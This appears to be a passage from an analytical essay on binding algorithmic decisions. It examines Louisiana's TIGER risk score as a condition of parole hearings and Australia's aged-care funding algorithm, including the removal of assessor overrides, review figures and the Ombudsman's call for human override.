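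Nordyke and the sociologist Ed Shihadeh used 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people who had left Louisiana's prisons. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article promoting the project, reports that TIGER was at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the 13-question form it replaced, and that about 42% of parolees returned to prison within five years. Predicting that nobody would return would therefore have been right about 58% of the time. If "accuracy" means the share of correct predictions, the old form was only slightly better than that and TIGER was clearly better, although it could still misjudge up to 200 people in every 1,000.

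In the LSU article, Rhett Covington, an assistant secretary of the corrections department, also expressed a belief that the tool is objective. He said that his staff previously had only their experience, and the biases that came with it, to help them "objectively evaluate individual prisoners". But he was mainly describing how parole officers divide their time, and did not propose taking decisions away from the parole board.

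Nordyke now objects to the use of TIGER to keep people in prison. But the parole board had considered the score since 2018, before the 2024 law, and LSU advertised this. Students in LSU's legal clinic cited low scores when they argued for a client's release. Some board members refused parole to anyone with a moderate or high score, while others treated the score as one factor among many.

### A low score becomes a condition of a hearing

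In early 2024 Louisiana's legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August that year. A separate law, by the Republican senator Patrick McMath, covers most people already in prison. Only those with a low TIGER rating can go before the parole board, and release requires a unanimous vote. The law also requires a longer period without disciplinary offences. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence, but in Louisiana a moderate score is enough to rule out a hearing.

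About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, though some would not qualify for parole anyway. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, officials cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the prisoner's score. The state paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023 and six a month after the law took effect.

The score probably does not explain that whole fall. Seventy cancelled hearings in four and a half months is about 16 a month, and the board would have refused some of those prisoners. The unanimous-vote requirement took effect at the same time, and Governor Jeff Landry had appointed five new members to the seven-member board. But the count of cancelled hearings leaves out people who never got a hearing date because of their score.

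Calvin Alexander's parole hearing was cancelled two months before it was due. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and entered drug treatment. His risk score was moderate. The score gives heavy weight to past parole violations, and he had once broken the terms of his parole on a 1994 conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew.

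According to ProPublica, most of TIGER's inputs are facts that a prisoner cannot change:

- the crimes he committed
- his age at first arrest
- his work history
- any marijuana convictions
- any earlier revocation of parole

Nothing a prisoner does in prison to reform himself affects the score, so he can't improve his chance of a hearing by improving his conduct. The score may still be accurate, since old facts can predict well.

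The score's inputs also reflect the effects of policing and poverty. Megan Stevenson, who studied Kentucky's bail law, pointed out that people from poor areas have had fewer chances to build a work history. She added that Black people's higher rate of drug convictions reflects heavier policing of their neighbourhoods rather than greater drug use. A parole board could discount an old marijuana conviction for this reason. But under the 2024 law, if that conviction moves a prisoner into the moderate group, the board never sees the case.

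Alonzo Allen had a moderate score and a record similar to Alexander's, but he got a parole hearing in 2021. His warden described Allen's work on his addiction and said he had kept taking classes even after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked Allen whether the score might be wrong, and Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, working as a truck driver and complying with the terms of his parole.

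One success is weak evidence that parole boards predict reoffending better than the score does. If 40 of every 100 people with a given score reoffend, a board choosing among them at random would still pick someone who succeeds 60% of the time. In the bail research, most judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and parole boards may be no better. A hearing is most likely to help when the board learns something relevant that the score omits, as it did from Allen's warden.

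The law also makes TIGER's mistakes harder to find because nobody will learn how the excluded prisoners would have behaved on parole, just as a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. Researchers can still follow these prisoners after they have served their time, but the prisoners will be older by then and will be released on different terms.

### Efficiency, punishment and the Constitution

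McMath told a Senate committee in February 2024 that unrealistic petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved early release. He wanted to "make the system run more efficiently and effectively". The board's annual reports offer little support for his claim, since the number of cases it heard had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Even a real backlog would not have required the score to be final. Staff could have scheduled low-risk prisoners first and given the others a later hearing.

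Landry was more interested in keeping people in prison. He blamed violent crime on lenient sentences and called the "revolving door" insulting. Nordyke had used the same image for the problem that TIGER was supposed to solve with counselling. Landry also regards early release as an insult to victims.

Two features of the reform suggest that faith in the TIGER score was not its main cause. Lawmakers abolished parole for future offenders without reference to any score, which makes little sense if they wanted better predictions of who was safe to release. And while a moderate rating prevents release, a low rating does not guarantee it, because a single board member can still block it by voting no. Lawmakers who fully trusted TIGER would have had reason to make both ratings binding. They may well have trusted it enough to find it a convenient filter, and its scientific origins probably made the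 filter easier to defend.

Legislators also let the tool's makers set the threshold for a hearing by adopting the tool's categories, even though the makers had built the tool to guide counselling.

The main constitutional objection concerns people who committed their crimes before 2024. The US Constitution prohibits laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that Louisiana's law appears to do this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence and prisoners cannot lower their scores.

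The Supreme Court's decisions leave room for argument. In *Weaver v. Graham* (1981), it refused to let Florida reduce the good-conduct credits that were available when a prisoner committed his crime. In *California Department of Corrections v. Morales* (1995) and *Garner v. Jones* (2000), it was more tolerant of rules that made prisoners wait longer between parole hearings. It asked whether such a rule created a significant risk of longer imprisonment, and gave weight to the boards' power to hold earlier hearings for prisoners who deserved them. Louisiana's board has no such power over a prisoner with a moderate score, which helps Starr's argument. The state could answer that no prisoner was promised parole and that many of the excluded prisoners would not have received it.

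### How Australia's tool sets a funding level

In Australia, an algorithm decides how much help an older person gets through Support at Home, a programme that pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with showering. The programme began on 1 November 2025, when the Aged Care Act 2024 took effect, and has eight levels of ongoing funding, from about $11,000 to about $78,000 a year.

An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool includes 11 clinical questionnaires and tests for things such as memory, depression and mobility, which the assessor uses as needed. An algorithm then converts the answers into a funding level, and a separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue. An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision.

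The first algorithm is not a machine-learning system that adjusts itself to new data. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes it as rules-based. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law set out three layers of calculation:

1. The algorithm identifies what the person is able to do.
2. It considers how far the person's needs are already being met.
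3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and a similar amount of help.

The first layer treats two widowers alike if both need help to shower and can't cook. If one has a daughter next door who helps him shower and cooks for him, the second layer can treat them differently. If the other also has a failing memory, the third layer may raise his level further.

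The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers. The third uses regression equations that give each factor a weight derived from data. In October 2025, an official noted in an internal email that the Rules did not specify these equations. A lawyer reading the Rules could therefore follow much of the widower's assessment but could not work out how much his memory should count.

### The override disappears

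Assessors used to have wide discretion over funding, and they could depart from the new tool's recommendation until the end of October 2025. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the decision to end this discretion came before the 2024–25 budget, well over a year before it took effect. Lynda Henderson, who was on a working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the group had intended the tool to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments.

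The department prepared to notify assessment organisations on 31 October, the day before the new programme started. Under its revised manual, an assessor could still override the tool to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care. But if the assessor recommended ongoing support at home, the level computed by the tool was final. The override button remained in the software for the permitted uses. The department planned to monitor it and raise any other use with the assessors' employers, initially in a "supportive and educational" way.

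Officials relied on section 81-10 of the Rules. They described its criteria for each level as prescriptive and concluded that nobody could recommend or approve a level other than the tool's. Paul Scarr, an opposition senator, objected that the section does not mention overrides. He sits on the committee that examines such rules, and said in *Senate Speech* (2026) that the committee had seen no suggestion that guidelines would prevent overrides.

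Scarr's observation does not refute the department's reading. If a rule assigns level 5 to everyone who meets certain criteria, a delegate who awards one of them level 6 breaks the rule even if it doesn't mention overrides. Similar reasoning underlies the German law that permits fully automatic decisions only where an official has no discretion. But Scarr had a good point about scrutiny, because a senator could have read the section without realising that it would end the assessor's power to correct a bad result.

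The department's stated reason was to ensure "consistent and equitable outcomes for older people". It expected assessors to ask how it knew the algorithm would be right without their clinical judgment. Its prepared answer defended the algorithm's accuracy by saying that it drew on more than 22,000 assessments, and added that assessors would still use their judgment when they filled in the tool. Officials do not argue in the released papers that assessors are prejudiced or that a computer is neutral, but the department withheld legal advice and internal deliberations, so it may have had other reasons.

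An assessor who thinks the widower needs level 6 can no longer record level 6 with an explanation, but can still describe his memory as slightly worse than it is. If assessors do this, they still exercise discretion, but an auditor would have more trouble finding it in their answers than in a list of overrides with reasons. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department attributes wrong results to what assessors enter, which makes the quality of their answers even more important.

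### What 22,002 assessments could show

The figure of 22,000 comes from a three-month trial that began in April 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. The consultants assumed that the system would run alongside funding decisions rather than determine them, at least in the first year. They called it prudent to run such a system for a period before it directly affected anyone's funding.

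They also stated that it was outside their scope to examine whether the system would perform well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker". They had examined the data but not the algorithm, and they considered it important that a person might still make the final decision. Their opinion is therefore not evidence for or against removing the override.

The trial also collected data on some measures from only a small share of participants. Fewer than 3% (about 660 people) completed each of three scales, one for depression and two for incontinence. The consultants thought most people probably did not need those scales. Few participants took the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors that the tests were important.

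None of this tested the algorithm's decisions. The department later confirmed to senators that the algorithm was not part of the live trial and that staff had developed and tested it internally, as the opposition senator Anne Ruston recounted in the debate published as OpenAustralia's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026). Building a formula from past assessments is normal, but it does not show whether a widower at level 4 gets enough help to stay safely at home.

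Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they needed. If the algorithm reproduces those estimates, it may apply expert opinion more consistently than individual assessors do, but it will also miss whatever the experts missed. The article objects that each of the 11 instruments has an error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. They may, though errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. More seriously, the article also reports that no studies show how well the tool's results predict the services people use or what happens to them. The evidence Meehl collected for statistical prediction came from comparing forecasts with later events, and Australia has no such comparison for this tool.

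### Why the review figures are not an error rate

People have 28 days from the decision to ask the department to reconsider their funding level. About 800 had done so by late March 2026, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The Aged Care Guide gives the results of 541 requests.

| Result of the request | Number | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer affirmed the decision | 92 | 17% |
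| Reviewer varied the decision or set it aside | 132 | 24% |
| Person withdrew the request | 215 | 40% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on (59%), which shows that a substantial number of people received a wrong decision the first time. That rate can't be applied to all decisions, because people mostly ask for a review when they have reason to think they got too little, and those who got too much have no reason to ask.

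Comparing the 132 corrections with all assessments is equally misleading, because it makes the problem look negligible. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if the following year was similar, the corrections would amount to less than 0.1% of a year's decisions. But many people with a wrong result may not have known they could challenge it, or may have been too ill to try. The Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne also described a couple who avoided an assessment altogether because they were so afraid of a low result, and neither calculation includes them.

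The reasons for the 132 corrections are also unclear. On the department's reading of the Rules, a reviewer would have no more freedom than an assessor to choose a different level for the same answers, but could correct an answer or take account of something the assessor had missed. If reviewers kept to that, the figures mostly measure mistakes in the information entered. An algorithm that gave too little weight to memory loss would produce the same level again on review, and the reviewer would affirm it.

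A better measure would need a random sample, like the one German tax offices take from the returns that their filter passes. The department could choose 1,000 recent cases at random and ask two experienced clinicians to set a level for each without knowing the tool's answer. If the clinicians disagreed with the tool much more often than with each other, and usually thought its level too low, this would be good evidence of a fault in the formula.

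### The government's case for a uniform result

In the debate on 2 July 2026, Senator Nita Green argued for the government that people with very similar needs had received very different amounts under the old programme, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20% to 25% of the packages assessors approved in 2024–25 were at level 4, the programme's highest level, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions.

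This is the best argument for the policy. If two people with the same needs get different funding because one met a generous assessor, giving every assessor an unlimited override could bring the problem back. Allman-Payne replied that the figures did not prove unfairness, because some places might have more people with complex needs. She was right, but a difference this large would be surprising if assessors everywhere applied the same standard. The department could test this by comparing people in different places who gave the same answers.

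Green also cited $4 billion that had built up unspent in people's accounts under the old programme. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, has treated this money as incorrectly allocated. Some of it may have been, but people also leave money unspent because they can't find a carer or are saving it for an emergency.

Her remaining arguments were about money and waiting. The department expected the opposition's bill to add significant costs and about five months to waiting times, though Green did not explain how it had reached that estimate. Overrides that raise the average cost per person leave money for fewer people, an effect assessors don't see because they see one client at a time. For example, $300 million would pay for 10,000 people at an average of $30,000 each. If overrides raised the average to $33,000, the same money would cover about 9,090 people, and the other 910 would wait longer.

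That reasoning assumes that overrides usually raise funding, which is plausible. But the same calculation would favour an algorithm that set everyone's level too low, because that would also shorten the queue. Allman-Payne took Green's warning about cost as confirmation that the government had designed the tool to save money. The decision came during budget preparations, which also suggests that cost mattered. This does not show that it was the only reason, and the department's papers consistently mention equal treatment.

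The department also had options between an unlimited override and none. It could have required a supervisor to approve each override, as Allegheny County did for some decisions on its child welfare hotline, and published how often assessors in each region used overrides. If assessors in one state raised levels three times as often as those elsewhere, the department could have investigated them. This would have cost more than a fixed result, but it would have addressed the regional differences that Green described.

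### The Senate votes to restore the override

Opposition to the policy grew during the first half of 2026. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when clients have larger budgets, so their examples need checking, but charities and clinicians made similar complaints. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, asked that assessors be allowed to override clearly wrong decisions. It cited the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine's view that the algorithm was not clinically robust.

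In June the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool. As Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reported, the review would not consider whether to restore human oversight. The opposition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock then sponsored a bill to do so. It would have:

- let assessors override or adjust the algorithm's recommendation on the basis of their professional judgment
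- required each decision notice to explain how the assessor had used the algorithm and how professional judgment had affected the outcome
- given anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to a fresh assessment if they believed the algorithm had classified them wrongly

The Senate passed the bill on 2 July despite the government's opposition, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill also needed to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. The Senate voted against the tool again in August, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation*. Assessors still could not change the tool's results in October.

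On the day the Senate passed the bill, Rae promised a separate form of human intervention. The government would legislate to let assessors escalate a case to the "system governor", the Act's title for the head of the department, if the tool had not fully captured a person's complex circumstances. The system governor could then adjust the result. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) describes this promise as a retreat.

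### The Ombudsman and Robodebt

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the tool in April and published the findings on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman considered the department's administration of the system unreasonable. The Ombudsman agreed with the department that current law did not allow assessors to replace the tool's decisions, and recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision if the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests.

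The investigation's conclusions concern how the department ran and explained the system. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so it does not settle the dispute about accuracy. The department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the more than 200,000 from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that those assessments were done with earlier versions of the tool and under earlier legislation.

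The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are reasonable, because regression equations are fairly easy to check but hard to reconstruct without access to them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, nearly a year after making the results binding. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce an assessment.

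The official was discussing a recommendation of the royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that automated the recovery of welfare debts. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took people's annual income, spread it evenly across the year, and demanded money back if the average did not match what they had reported each fortnight. This was unlawful, and it produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. Critics have called the home-care tool "robo aged care". Both schemes left the people affected to find and challenge errors themselves after the government had reduced human checking. But the schemes differ in two ways. A casual worker could disprove a Robodebt calculation with payslips, whereas no document shows which funding level a frail person needs, and the aged care algorithm has a legal basis that Robodebt lacked. The royal commission recommended that people have a clear way to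 seek review, explanations in plain language, and public access to the rules and algorithms, and that a body audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman found that the department had not complied with these recommendations.

### Exceptional cases and ordinary errors

The department only noted the Ombudsman's recommendation for a human override and referred to the government's own plan. The government expects its route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

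| Arrangement | Who can change an ongoing funding level | When |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 November 2025 | The assessor | When professional judgment calls for it |
| Since 1 November 2025 | Nobody at the assessment stage; a reviewer later, on request | When the original decision was wrong under the Rules |
| Senate's bill | The assessor | When professional judgment calls for it, with an explanation in the notice |
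| Ombudsman's recommendation | The delegate who makes the decision | When the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests |
| Government's plan for 2027 | The head of the department | When exceptional circumstances are not fully captured by the tool |

The Ombudsman's version partly addresses the government's concern about inconsistency by limiting the grounds for a change. But many delegates could still apply those grounds, and "best interests" is a broad phrase. The government's plan gives the power to one office, which should make decisions more consistent, but a person in urgent need may have to wait for that office to act.

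The plan suits rare errors much better than faults in the formula. An assessor might find that a client has an unusual combination of disabilities that the questions don't cover, and ask for a higher level. But motor neurone disease can take away a person's ability to walk, swallow and breathe within a few years. If the tool gives someone in the early stages the same level as a person with a stable condition and similar current abilities, it will do so for almost everyone newly diagnosed. Their circumstances would be normal for the disease, so an official could reasonably refuse to call them exceptional. Fixing this would require changing the formula, perhaps by adding the expected course of the illness to the third layer.

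The government has also announced an independent review of the mechanisms that set funding levels and priority, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers compare a random sample of results with clinicians' judgments, they could find such a fault. They could also find that assessors' objections come mainly from a few unusual cases, which would strengthen the argument for the narrower route.
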